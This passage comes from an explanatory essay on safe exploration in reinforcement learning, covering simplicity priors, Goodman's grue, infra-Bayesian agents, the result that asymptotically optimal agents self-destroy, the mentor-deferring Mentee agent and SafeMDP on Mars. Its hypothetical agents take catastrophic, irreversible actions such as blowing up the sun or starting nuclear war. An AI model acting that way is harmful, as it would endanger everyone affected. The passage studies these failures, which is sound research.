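$$2^{-20}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

or about one in a million, and a thousand years of astronomy would leave them unchanged.

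Whether that is low enough again depends on the stakes. At these odds, the agent should blow up the sun if the promised gain is more than about a million times the possible loss, and it would do so without any evidence in favor.

A bounded reward scale offers some protection. If the agent's life is now worth $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, it can gain at most $1-s$ by blowing up the sun, and it can lose $s$. The possible gain is more than a million times the loss only when $s$ is less than about a millionth. An agent with $s = 1/2$ would have reason to blow up the sun only if it considered the exception at least as probable as ordinary physics.

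But the protection depends on what the top of the scale stands for. If it stands for a civilization around a hundred billion stars, and each star counts equally, life around one star is worth only $10^{-11}$. The exception would then have to take at least 37 bits to specify before the agent could safely disregard it.

If the reward scale has no upper limit, a penalty on the length of hypotheses can't offset the gains they promise. Changing a promised gain from $10^{10}$ times the stake to $10^{100}$ times takes one more digit in the exponent. That digit adds a little over three bits, which makes the hypothesis about ten times less probable, while the promised gain grows by a factor of $10^{90}$. Several commenters compared the problem to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money from someone by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth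 paying for.

One possible answer is that every such exception has a mirror image, a hypothesis that fits the evidence just as well but predicts the same good things in the year 2300 if the sun is still there. If the two hypotheses are equally long and predict equally large benefits, they cancel, and the choice depends only on ordinary physics. But they have to cancel almost exactly. If the mirror image takes one more bit to describe, it is only half as probable, and half of the enormous expected benefit remains.

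In the online discussion, the critic of the learning phase concluded that its usefulness depends on the agent's prior. An agent with a good prior explores sensibly without being forced to, while forcing an agent with a bad prior to explore may leave dangerous hypotheses untested. A learning phase would be useful for priors in between, which reliably become good after some forced experience, but the critic knew of no proposal for such a prior. The proposer replied that a real agent would need training even with a perfect formula for the prior, because it can't work out all the formula's consequences at once and would at first act on a distorted version of it. That is a reason to train an agent, but training still wouldn't test what happens when the sun explodes.

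### Why a penalty of 20 bits depends on the language

The length of a program in bits depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter cite the invariance theorem, a standard result that switching from one universal language to another changes the length of the shortest program for anything by at most a constant, which is roughly the length of a translator between the languages.

For an agent that only predicts, this is usually good enough. When a predictor uses a universal prior on a computable sequence of zeros and ones, its total number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. A poor choice of language therefore adds a limited number of mistakes. For example, a predictor might give too much weight to the hypothesis that the sun rises every day until 1 March and never again. When the sun rises on 2 March, the predictor drops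 the hypothesis after one bad forecast.

An agent that chooses its actions may never get that correction. If its language makes the hell hypothesis short, the agent keeps its arm down and never sees evidence against the hypothesis. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI.

Suppose a language has the exception about the sun built in, so that a program for physics includes it unless the programmer adds 20 bits to switch it off. The odds are then about a million to one in favor of the exception. They differ from the odds under the earlier language by a factor of $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. Both languages can express every computable environment, so both produce universal priors. The theory fixes the odds only up to a factor that depends on the language, and if no evidence bears on the exception, no amount of experience shrinks that factor.

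Some commenters suspected, though they admitted they had no proof, that the problem would arise only in a language designed to cause it, and that an ordinary one such as C++ would be fine. This seems reasonable, because the designers of C++ didn't have the sun in mind. But accepting it means trusting that human habits of description, which people formed in a world where nobody had blown up the sun, suit our world.

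### Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined something as "grue" if it is examined before a certain time $t$ and is green, or is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined before $t$ is both green and grue. These observations therefore fit both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all are grue, but the two hypotheses differ on the color of emeralds first examined after $t$. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is the question of which regularities we may extend to new cases.

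Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a speaker starts with. To an English speaker, "grue" seems more complicated because its definition mentions a time, $t$. Let "bleen" apply to things that someone examines before $t$ and finds blue, and to green things that nobody examines before $t$. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as applying to grue things that someone examines before $t$ and bleen things that nobody does, so for that speaker the definition of "green" mentions a time. The choice between two programming languages poses the same difficulty, since each language makes its own built-in terms short.

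Goodman's solution was to look at the history of our words. People have successfully used "green" in predictions many times and "grue" hardly ever, so he called "green" better entrenched. This explains which predictions we regard as reasonable, but not why those predictions should come true.

The emerald case is also easier than the sun in one respect. After $t$, anyone can dig up a new emerald and look at it. Someone who bet on grue loses the bet and can drop the hypothesis. Only a disastrous action can test the exception about the sun, so the agent has to decide between the hypotheses before it can see the evidence.

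### The case for a simplicity prior

Despite these problems, there are good arguments for penalizing exceptions. The first is that any prior over programs must eventually give very long programs very little weight, whatever language they are written in. This is because there are infinitely many programs, but the probabilities of rival hypotheses can't add up to more than 1. At most a thousand hypotheses, for example, can each have a probability of one in a thousand or more.

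Ordinary physics has one version with no exceptions and an enormous number with one exception. About a million exceptions are 20 bits long. If the agent gives them, combined, as much weight as ordinary physics, each gets about a millionth of that weight on average. A strange language could raise the weight of a few exceptions, but not of all of them. An agent therefore needs a reason to single out the exception about the sun, though this argument doesn't show that it is among the improbable ones.

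The second argument is that people have rarely found one particular object that is an exception to a physical law, though they have sometimes had to revise their laws after reaching new temperatures, altitudes or materials. In 2018 Taylor listed the symmetry of physical laws across space and time among the features of our universe that make many traps avoidable.

Ordinary experience can therefore reduce the probability of an exception, even though it can't test the exception itself. Suppose an agent doesn't know what fraction of new kinds of action produce exceptions, and it considers every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. At the start, it assigns a probability of 1/2 that blowing up the sun would produce one. After it tries 10,000 other new kinds of action and finds no exceptions, that probability falls to 1 in 10,002, by Laplace's rule of succession. It falls because the evidence has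 ruled out all the worlds in which one of those earlier actions produced an exception.

The odds of the world in which the sun is the only exception, compared with a world that has no exceptions, are still 1 to 10,001, exactly as they were before the agent tried anything. The calculation supports the modest version of the claim about clues, which is that the surviving hypotheses have a small combined probability. But it works only if the agent's prior treats blowing up the sun as another action of the same general kind.

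A simplicity prior also resolves the arm case. If the hell hypothesis takes 20 extra bits to describe, the agent should lift its arm whenever the lasting gain is more than about a millionth of what it risks. In the example above, it risks 0.9 to gain 0.05, so it lifts the arm at once. If the hypothesis that blowing up the sun is beneficial also takes 20 extra bits, the agent won't blow it up unless the promised gain is about a million times what it risks.

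Kosoy concluded from the arm example that some optimism is part of what we mean by rationality. This optimism has to be selective, because an agent that generally expected untried actions to turn out well would lift its arm but might also blow up the sun. A simplicity prior is optimistic only in the sense that it gives high probability to the known laws continuing to hold. Those laws predict that lifting the arm will turn out well and that exploding the sun will turn out badly.

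### Judging by the worst case

Another response is to stop giving exact probabilities to hypotheses that evidence can't separate. This is the idea behind infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and a coauthor introduced in 2020. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep a whole set of probability distributions without deciding how likely each one is. In a simplified form, it values a policy $\pi$ at

$$\underline V(\pi)=\min_{\mu\in\mathcal C}V_\mu(\pi),$$

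where $\mathcal C$ is the set and $V_\mu(\pi)$ is the expected value of the policy under one member of it. The agent then picks the policy whose worst case is best. The full theory also has a rule for updating on observations, which keeps track of value from outcomes that the agent has since ruled out so that its later choices agree with its original plan.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this kind and tested it on a game they call the trap bandit. The game has two levers, which researchers call arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the lever that gives rewards more often also carries some chance of a loss of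 1,000.

The lever with the lower reward behaves identically in safe and risky worlds. By pulling it, the agent can learn which lever has the higher reward, and therefore where the trap would be if there were one, but not whether there is one. The agent can find that out only by pulling the other lever, and each pull risks the catastrophe.

Aryal and colleagues compared their infra-Bayesian agent with ordinary Bayesian agents that start with a definite probability that the world is risky. One Bayesian agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and another uses Thompson sampling, a form of the posterior sampling that did badly at the panel. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, though it has an ordinary prior over which lever gives more reward. Regret here is the total expected reward an agent loses over a run compared with the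 best policy for the true world.

| Chance that a world is risky | Agent | Its prior probability of risk | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
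| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior when most worlds were risky, and far better than one whose prior made risk very unlikely. But when most worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent.

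The regret figures fit runs of 100 pulls, with a catastrophe on one in a hundred pulls of the trapped lever. If so, each pull of the trapped lever earns 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other lever, and a median regret of 9.6 means one pull of the trapped lever. In a safe world, each pull of the worse lever earns 0.4 less than a pull of the better one, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse lever 99 times out of 100. It earns about 30 over the run, while an agent that knew the world was safe would earn about 70. Like the agent with the unlifted arm, it avoids a harmless action and so doesn't find out that the action is harmless.

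With the same numbers, once the Bayesian agent knows which lever gives more reward, that lever has an expected reward of $0.7-10q$, where $q$ is the probability the agent assigns to the risk, and the other has 0.3. The agent therefore avoids the suspect lever whenever $q$ is above 4 per cent. The agent that failed started with $q$ at 1 per cent when the true probability was 99 per cent. A Bayesian agent with a mildly cautious prior would have avoided most of the loss, though its designers would have needed some reason to choose that prior.

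In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the chance that each lever pays can change on every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second because its worst case is better. It would keep doing so even if the first lever paid more for a long time, since something in the environment might be making that lever look attractive only to lower its payoff later. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct when the past gives no information about the future. They also acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would pull the same lever.

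These experiments are a proof of concept with two levers, a handful of hypotheses and no lasting states. A loss of 1,000 is large but not irreversible, because the agent still has the same two levers afterwards. A Bayesian agent that was wrong about the risk can learn from the loss and switch, but in a real trap it would learn too late to switch. Aryal and colleagues list decisions that unfold over several steps as future work, and an agent would need to handle those before anyone could test it on a trap in Kosoy's sense.

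Under the worst-case rule, no promised gain can justify blowing up the sun if the agent's set of possible worlds includes one with ordinary physics, because the worst case is then ruin. But if the set also includes a world where lifting the arm leads to hell, the agent never lifts it, however improbable anyone else would consider that world. If the set includes yet another world where keeping the arm down leads to hell, both choices have a worst case of 0, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. The designers therefore have to keep groundless hells out of the set while leaving real dangers in, and they have to rely on their own prior where no clue distinguishes the two.

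## An agent that has to try everything

An agent with a dogmatic prior never explores, however much it could gain. One way to avoid this is to require the agent to be asymptotically optimal, which means that in any computable environment it eventually does as well as possible from the position it has reached. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that under one assumption about the true environment, such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

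### What the guarantee requires

Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined a strong and a weak version of the guarantee in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Write $h_{<t}$ for everything that has happened before turn $t$. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, for every computable environment $\nu$,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1,}$$

where $V^*_\nu$ is the best value attainable from that point and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of continuing with $\pi$. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all turns so far goes to zero, which leaves room for costly experiments as long as they become rare. For example, suppose one slot machine pays two times in three and another one time in three. A strongly optimal agent must choose the better machine with a probability that approaches 1. For a weakly optimal agent, it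 is enough that the fraction of turns spent on the better machine approaches 1.

Both versions compare the agent only with what is still possible, so an agent already in a trap meets the standard, just as the agent in Hell did at the two-button panel. For this reason, *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents software for running small versions of these agents, recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt".

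### The Try Everything Lemma

Cohen and colleagues call their assumption No Heaven. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in the true environment $\mu$ no course of action may have a value that approaches 1:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^{\pi}_\mu(h_{<t})<1\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

The assumption still allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often. If the agent gets 1 on every second turn and 0 on the others, its value stays near ½ when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The assumption excludes only worlds where rewards can stay near the maximum for most of the agent's horizon, either repeatedly or permanently.

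The lemma concerns situations that a computer program could recognize from the agent's history, such as "the agent is standing in the kitchen". Let $C$ be any such situation, $\pi$ any deterministic policy that a computer could carry out, and $m$ any number of turns. Let $N_C$ be the number of times $C$ occurs, and $N_{C,\pi,m}$ the number of those times from which the agent does exactly what $\pi$ prescribes for the next $m$ turns. If $\mu$ satisfies the No Heaven Assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then

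$$P\big(N_C=\infty\ \Rightarrow\ N_{C,\pi,m}=\infty\big)=1.$$

In other words, if a situation keeps recurring, the agent carries out every possible plan from it infinitely often.

To see why, imagine an agent that walks past a hatch infinitely often but opens it only twice. Another computable environment, $\nu$, behaves exactly like $\mu$ until someone opens the hatch a third time, and then gives a reward of 1 on every turn forever. The agent never opens the hatch a third time, so it sees and does the same things with the same probabilities in $\nu$ as in $\mu$. Whenever it stands at the hatch in $\nu$, the best attainable value is 1, but the value it actually gets stays below 1 by some margin, because its rewards are those of $\mu$ and $\mu$ has no heaven. Since the agent returns to the hatch infinitely often, the gap between these values doesn't go to zero. Strong asymptotic optimality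 requires the gap to go to zero in every computable environment, including $\nu$, so the agent can't be strongly asymptotically optimal.

The same argument works if the agent opens the hatch two million times and then stops, because in another environment the next opening reveals the treasure. For plans longer than one turn, Cohen and colleagues use induction. If the agent carries out the first $m-1$ steps of an $m$-step plan infinitely often but completes the plan only finitely many times, it keeps stopping one step short of a possible treasure, and the hatch argument applies to that last step.

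The environment $\nu$ is a treasure hypothesis without a clue, since it assigns the same probability as $\mu$ to everything the agent has seen. Leike and Hutter used a similar construction, with a hell behind every departure from a fixed policy, and got an agent that never explores. Here there is a heaven behind every neglected action, so the agent can never stop exploring. Their dogmatic agent follows the policy because its prior gives the hell a large weight. The weight of the heaven doesn't matter here, because a guarantee for every environment has to hold in $\nu$ even if the agent considers $\nu$ almost impossible.

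### From trying everything to destruction

An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation keeps recurring from which some fixed plan of $k$ turns would cause the event with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan infinitely often. The probability that it has done so $n$ times, without overlaps, and the event still hasn't happened is at most

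$$(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which goes to zero. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is 37 per cent after a hundred attempts and 0.004 per cent after a thousand. Cohen and colleagues conclude that every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. Destruction is one such event. They deliberately leave its definition open, since the theorem holds whether "destroyed" means that all later rewards are 0, that the agent's actions no longer affect anything, or something else.

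Staying away from dangerous places doesn't protect the agent, because the plans it has to try can be any length. If the agent is often in its kitchen and a cliff is two hundred steps away, "walk to the cliff and step off" is one of those plans. This also matters for weakly optimal agents, whose lemma covers only situations that recur on a positive fraction of turns. Being in the kitchen easily meets that condition, even if being at the edge of the cliff does not.

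The agent can escape destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They argue informally that an advanced agent in the real world couldn't lose every means of destroying itself without losing much of its ability to do anything else, noting that staff at psychiatric hospitals have to worry even about pens. They acknowledge that a chess program can't destroy itself and is no less capable as a result. The theorem also doesn't exclude a world that becomes safe because someone has fenced off the cliffs.

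Jan Leike had stated the dilemma in his 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. An asymptotically optimal agent can't leave any trap unexplored, he wrote, because there might be treasure in it. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with this formulation: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." Cohen and colleagues later stated the exact assumption, proved the result, and extended it from traps to events of any kind.

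Their result applies to agents that theorists have already designed. The same three researchers presented a strongly optimal agent called Inq in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and that probability goes to zero. BayesExp, an earlier and weakly optimal agent, explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. According to Cohen and colleagues, both agents try everything even in a world that contains a heaven.

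Simpler forms of exploration can fail to meet the guarantee. For example, an agent might explore on turn $t$ with probability $1/t$ and face a door that opens only on turns 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of times it explores while the door is open is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which adds up to 1 over its infinite life. It has about a 29 per cent chance of never exploring while the door is open.

Cohen and colleagues also object to the common alternative of assuming that no mistake is permanent. They think this differs from most simplifying assumptions because an algorithm that relies on it can fail catastrophically where recovery is impossible. By contrast, an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse on another kind.

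### Whether knowing physics removes the need to explore

In an online discussion of Cohen's post about the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one commenter objected that people don't explore like this. The commenter didn't wander around looking for piles of cash on the sidewalk, because they could tell from general knowledge what to expect. The guarantee covers universes where the laws of physics suddenly change tomorrow. The commenter argued that since we know they won't, we can get optimal results without exhaustive exploration.

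Cohen agreed that an optimal policy exists for the true environment and that someone could follow it. But he said that we are only "pretty sure" about the laws of physics, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty we must either forgo knowledge, and perhaps good policies with it, or destroy ourselves. As an example of the cautious choice, he mentioned slowing some areas of science because of the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some discovery might by default devastate civilization.

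The commenter is right that the theorem depends on the size of the class. The room with the door and the lamp shows how much. Suppose the agent considers only the original two hypotheses, and goes through the door once it has seen ten more green flashes than red. In the treasure world it reaches that margin with probability 1 and then earns the maximum. In the trap world its chance of ever reaching the margin is

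$$\left(\frac{1/3}{2/3}\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1{,}024},$$

and otherwise it stays in the room, which is the best it can do there. This agent is strongly asymptotically optimal over its two environments, yet in the trap world it survives forever with a probability of 99.9 per cent.

On a third hypothesis, the lamp flashes mostly red, exactly as in the trap world, but the door leads to treasure. To be asymptotically optimal in this world too, the agent must eventually go through the door despite the red flashes. It can't distinguish this world from the trap world until it has gone through, so it must also go through in the trap world, with probability 1. This holds even if the third hypothesis has a prior probability of one in a trillion. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can't rely on any clue if it also wants a guarantee for the worlds in which that clue misleads it, but it gives no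 reason to think that clues are weak or rare.

Considering only worlds with constant physics rules out the hatch that opens onto heaven on the third attempt. It doesn't settle whether an unfamiliar mushroom is poisonous, because the same physics allows either answer. Cohen is therefore right about what remains uncertain, but the theorem doesn't show, as he concludes, that such uncertainty always forces the choice he describes. Someone could send a slice of the mushroom to a laboratory instead of eating it. The choice is forced only when no safe test is available, and neither Cohen nor the commenter tried to establish how often that happens.

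One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing an enormous benefit. He had plenty of clues from watching other heavy things fall, but he couldn't get evidence against the hypothesis that he alone was an exception. The same is true of the hypothesis that exploding our sun would be beneficial.

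The paper also gives an example of what an agent loses by giving up the guarantee. An agent with $\gamma=0.9$ can take a safe action that always pays ½ or a doubtful one that pays 0 before some unknown turn $i$ and 1 from then on. It gives a probability of ½ to the doubtful action never paying, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each possible starting turn $i=0,1,2,\dots$ If it tries the doubtful action once on turn 0 and goes back to the safe one if that fails, its expected value is

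$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5=0.5875,$$

which is better than the 0.5 it would get by never trying. But if it tries on turn 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455,$$

so a Bayes-optimal agent never tries again. If the action in fact starts to pay on turn 500, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on. Cohen and colleagues regard this as reasonable behavior, given what happens to agents that keep trying. Hutter had once conjectured that AIXI, which is Bayes-optimal, would also be weakly asymptotically optimal, but it isn't, because it too can stop exploring.

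Another commenter asked why the paper didn't simply recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen answered that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, so knowing that a policy is Bayes-optimal is little help in predicting how much an agent will explore or whether it will stop at the right point. A different commenter wanted a guarantee weaker than asymptotic optimality and suggested comparing the agent only with strategies too simple to encode the single best answer, but then noticed that the obvious classes of simple strategies include some that pick the best answer by luck.

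### Acting on a sampled hypothesis

Posterior sampling, the method that did badly at the two-button panel, is weakly asymptotically optimal in general environments if the agent spends longer and longer periods acting on the hypotheses it draws. The posterior probability of the true environment doesn't go to zero, so the agent draws it infinitely often and gets to know the best policy well. If a false hypothesis predicts that another policy is better, the agent eventually draws that hypothesis, tries the policy and finds out that it isn't.

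Taylor's example of nuclear war shows what such a test can involve. If nothing changes the agent's 5 per cent credence that war is beneficial, the chance that it has started one within 20 draws is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

The chance passes one half at the fourteenth draw. An agent that maximized expected value with the same belief would start a war only if the supposed benefit were more than 19 times the harm, and drawing more often wouldn't make it more likely to start one.

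Clues help the sampling agent only after it has taken a risk. Suppose that after each draw it learns something from history or medicine that halves the odds that war is beneficial. Its chance of starting a war is 5 per cent on the first draw, 2.6 per cent on the second and 1.3 per cent on the third, and the total stays just below 10 per cent over any number of draws. Half of that total comes from the first draw, before the agent has any clues. To keep the total small, the agent would have to study before sampling, or start with a prior that gave very little weight to the hypothesis that war is beneficial.

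The prior also affects which policies a sampling agent explores. Leike points out that such an agent explores only policies that are optimal under some hypothesis it holds, whereas BayesExp explores everything from which it expects to learn. If nuclear war is terrible under all of a sampling agent's hypotheses, the agent never starts one as an experiment. This doesn't protect an agent with a universal prior, because every policy is rewarded in some computable environment. Leike also proves that the average regret per turn of posterior sampling goes to zero in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes, if the discounting meets some technical conditions. That result doesn't cover Taylor's example, because nobody can undo a nuclear war.

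Kosoy describes the same failure in a broader class of algorithms. Algorithms that achieve low regret across sufficiently general classes of environments have a random exploration phase, and she writes that they eventually enter every trap they encounter. She thinks people have to supply the missing knowledge, either by writing it into a formal specification or by taking part in the agent's learning, for example as advisers to whom the agent delegates decisions.

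### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues also let a person or another trusted agent do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, either takes the action with the highest expected value under its own beliefs or hands the turn to a mentor. It holds a prior over environments and another over the policies the mentor might be following. Mentee defers on a given turn with probability

$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge 1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\eta\, I_{m,k}}{m}\right),$$

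where $I_{m,k}$ is the amount Mentee expected, $k$ turns ago, to learn from letting the mentor act for $m$ turns, and $\eta$ sets how readily it defers. (On the first few turns, the sum leaves out values of $k$ that would reach back before the start.) Counted once for each pair of $m$ and $k$, the fractions in front add up to 1, so $\beta$ can't exceed 1. Including estimates from recent turns gives Mentee some chance of continuing to defer through a whole stretch of $m$ turns, which it may need if a lesson takes that long.

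Cohen and colleagues prove that $\beta$ goes to zero with probability 1 and that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They assume that Mentee's effective horizon stays bounded and that its prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The first result holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, measured as entropy. If it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would have to keep learning at a steady rate forever, which is impossible with finite uncertainty. The second holds because Mentee learns to predict accurately what its own policy and the mentor's would earn. If it were doing worse than the mentor, it would detect this and change its behavior.

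Neither result requires the mentor to be an expert, but exploration is only as safe as the mentor's actions. Mentee can still enter a trap when it isn't exploring, if it wrongly generalizes from what it has seen and mistakes a fatal action for a good one. Cohen and colleagues don't claim that Mentee is safe overall. Mentee doesn't have to try everything because its guarantee is weaker and doesn't require it to discover everything valuable. If the mentor never opens a harmless door with treasure behind it, Mentee may never open it either, and the guarantee still holds.

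Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid containing walls, traps and reward dispensers. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and a trap gave −30 on every turn after the agent entered it. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where all the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than Inq, BayesExp and a Thompson sampling agent, all of which explored until they fell into traps. It also collected more than its mentor, because it learned to return to the dispensers. It deferred to the mentor on only about 7 per cent of its turns.

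The size of the penalty largely decides this comparison. An agent that falls into a trap halfway through a run averages about −15 a turn, while one that stood on a dispenser the whole time would average only 0.75. The mentor has perfect knowledge of the traps, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a mentor is mistaken. The agents also had little chance to find clues for themselves, because each started with a separate prior for the contents of every cell, so finding a trap in one cell didn't change what it expected in the next.

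## A rover that judges unseen ground from ground nearby

On real ground, unlike in Mentee's grid, neighboring places tend to be alike, and a robot can use this to judge a slope before driving onto it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeMDP in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. They proved that if the ground can't change too sharply from one place to the next, the algorithm very probably avoids every unsafe place and still explores all the ground it could show to be safe.

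### How far one measurement reaches

SafeMDP treats the terrain as a finite number of places. The rover knows where each move leads, but not which places are safe. Every place $s$ has a safety value $r(s)$, which the rover can measure with some noise once it gets there. A place is safe if $r(s)$ is at least a threshold $h$, and I will call $r(s)-h$ its margin.

The main assumption is that the safety value is Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a known number $L$ such that for any two places

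$$|r(s)-r(s')|\le L\,d(s,s'),$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. Suppose the rover measures a margin of 0.5 where it stands, and the margin can change by at most 0.1 per metre. Then everything within 5 metres is safe. If the margin can change by 0.5 per metre, the same measurement certifies only 1 metre.

The measurement is a clue in the strict sense. With $L=0.1$, unsafe ground 3 metres away would mean a margin below 0.3 here, so a reading of 0.5 rules it out. With $L=0.5$, the margin here could be as high as 1.5 even with unsafe ground at that distance, so the same reading doesn't rule it out. The designers supply $L$, and its value determines which trap hypotheses the evidence can refute.

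A wrong value of $L$ can cause either kind of error. If the rover assumes 0.1 and the true value is 0.5, it may drive 4 metres and reach a margin of −1.5. If it assumes 0.5 on gentle ground, with places 1 metre apart and a margin of 0.4 everywhere, it never leaves its starting point. As with the exceptions for our sun, the rover has no evidence against a narrow pit that starts just beyond its last measurement, and rules it out only by assumption.

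### How the safe set grows

SafeMDP also needs a starting set of places that the designers know to be safe. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" without one.

To combine noisy measurements, the algorithm uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby places have correlated values. After $t$ measurements this gives a best estimate $\mu_t(s)$ for every place, visited or not, and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(s)$ that is small near the measurements and large far from them. The algorithm forms the interval

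$$\mu_t(s)\pm\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_t(s),$$

where a larger $\beta_t$ makes it more cautious. It keeps the tightest lower bound $l_t(s)$ and upper bound $u_t(s)$ found so far. A new place $s$ then counts as safe if some place $s'$ already in the safe set satisfies

$$l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h .$$

In the example with $L=0.1$, the rover can drive 5 metres and measure again. If the margin there is 0.4, it can certify another 4 metres. If the margin has fallen as steeply as the assumption allows, it is 0, and the rover can go no further in that direction.

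The rover must also be able to reach the new place and return to the old safe set over safe ground. The flat floor of a crater might pass the safety test at every point, but a rover that can't climb out would be stuck there.

To choose where to measure next, the algorithm finds the places in the safe set where a measurement as good as the upper bound $u_t$ would certify new ground, and sends the rover to the one it is most uncertain about. It therefore uses an optimistic estimate to choose among safe measurements, but a pessimistic one to decide where the rover may drive.

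Turchetta and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any $\delta$ the designers choose, the rover never visits an unsafe place. With the same probability, after a finite number of measurements it has certified everything that any algorithm could certify from that start with measurements accurate to $\varepsilon$. That number grows with the size of the region and somewhat faster than $1/\varepsilon^2$. The proof requires bounded noise and a known bound $B$ on a second measure of roughness, the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Roughly, the more jagged the function, the larger its norm.

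This guarantee is weaker than vanishing regret. A plateau behind a steep ridge may be safe, and a rover with a map might reach it over ground that barely meets the threshold. SafeMDP may never certify that route, and the guarantee would still hold.

### The Mars terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a digital map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, made from images taken by an orbiter. They modelled the rover on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees and can drive 20 metres before it gets new instructions from Earth. They divided the map into one-metre squares, and the rover could move up, down, left or right. They set the safety limit at 25 degrees, which is a rise of about 0.47 metres per horizontal metre, compared with 0.58 at the rover's true limit of 30 degrees.

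The rover started on fairly flat ground near a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the ground it could safely reach and went around the crater. A version that ignored the need to return soon got stuck. A version that ignored slopes crossed the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe climb, as did a rover that moved at random. A version that obeyed both requirements but didn't look for measurements that would expand the safe set stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

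But these runs did not use the settings that the theorem requires. The theorem calls for

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could give about the terrain. At $t=525$ and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is about 238,000 times $\gamma_t$. Turchetta and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 2, and used $L$ only to choose where to measure. They wanted to show that less cautious settings can be safe in practice, and they aimed for safety on each iteration instead of over the whole run. Those aims can differ a great deal. If every iteration carried an independent risk of 0.1 per cent, the risk over 525 iterations would be 41 per cent.

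The researchers also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good coverage, so the rover's success depended partly on people's knowledge of such terrain. The algorithm protects the rover only from the hazard it measures. In 2009 NASA's rover Spirit broke through a crust on Mars and got stuck in soft sand that a map of heights wouldn't show.

### Attempts to do without a known smoothness bound

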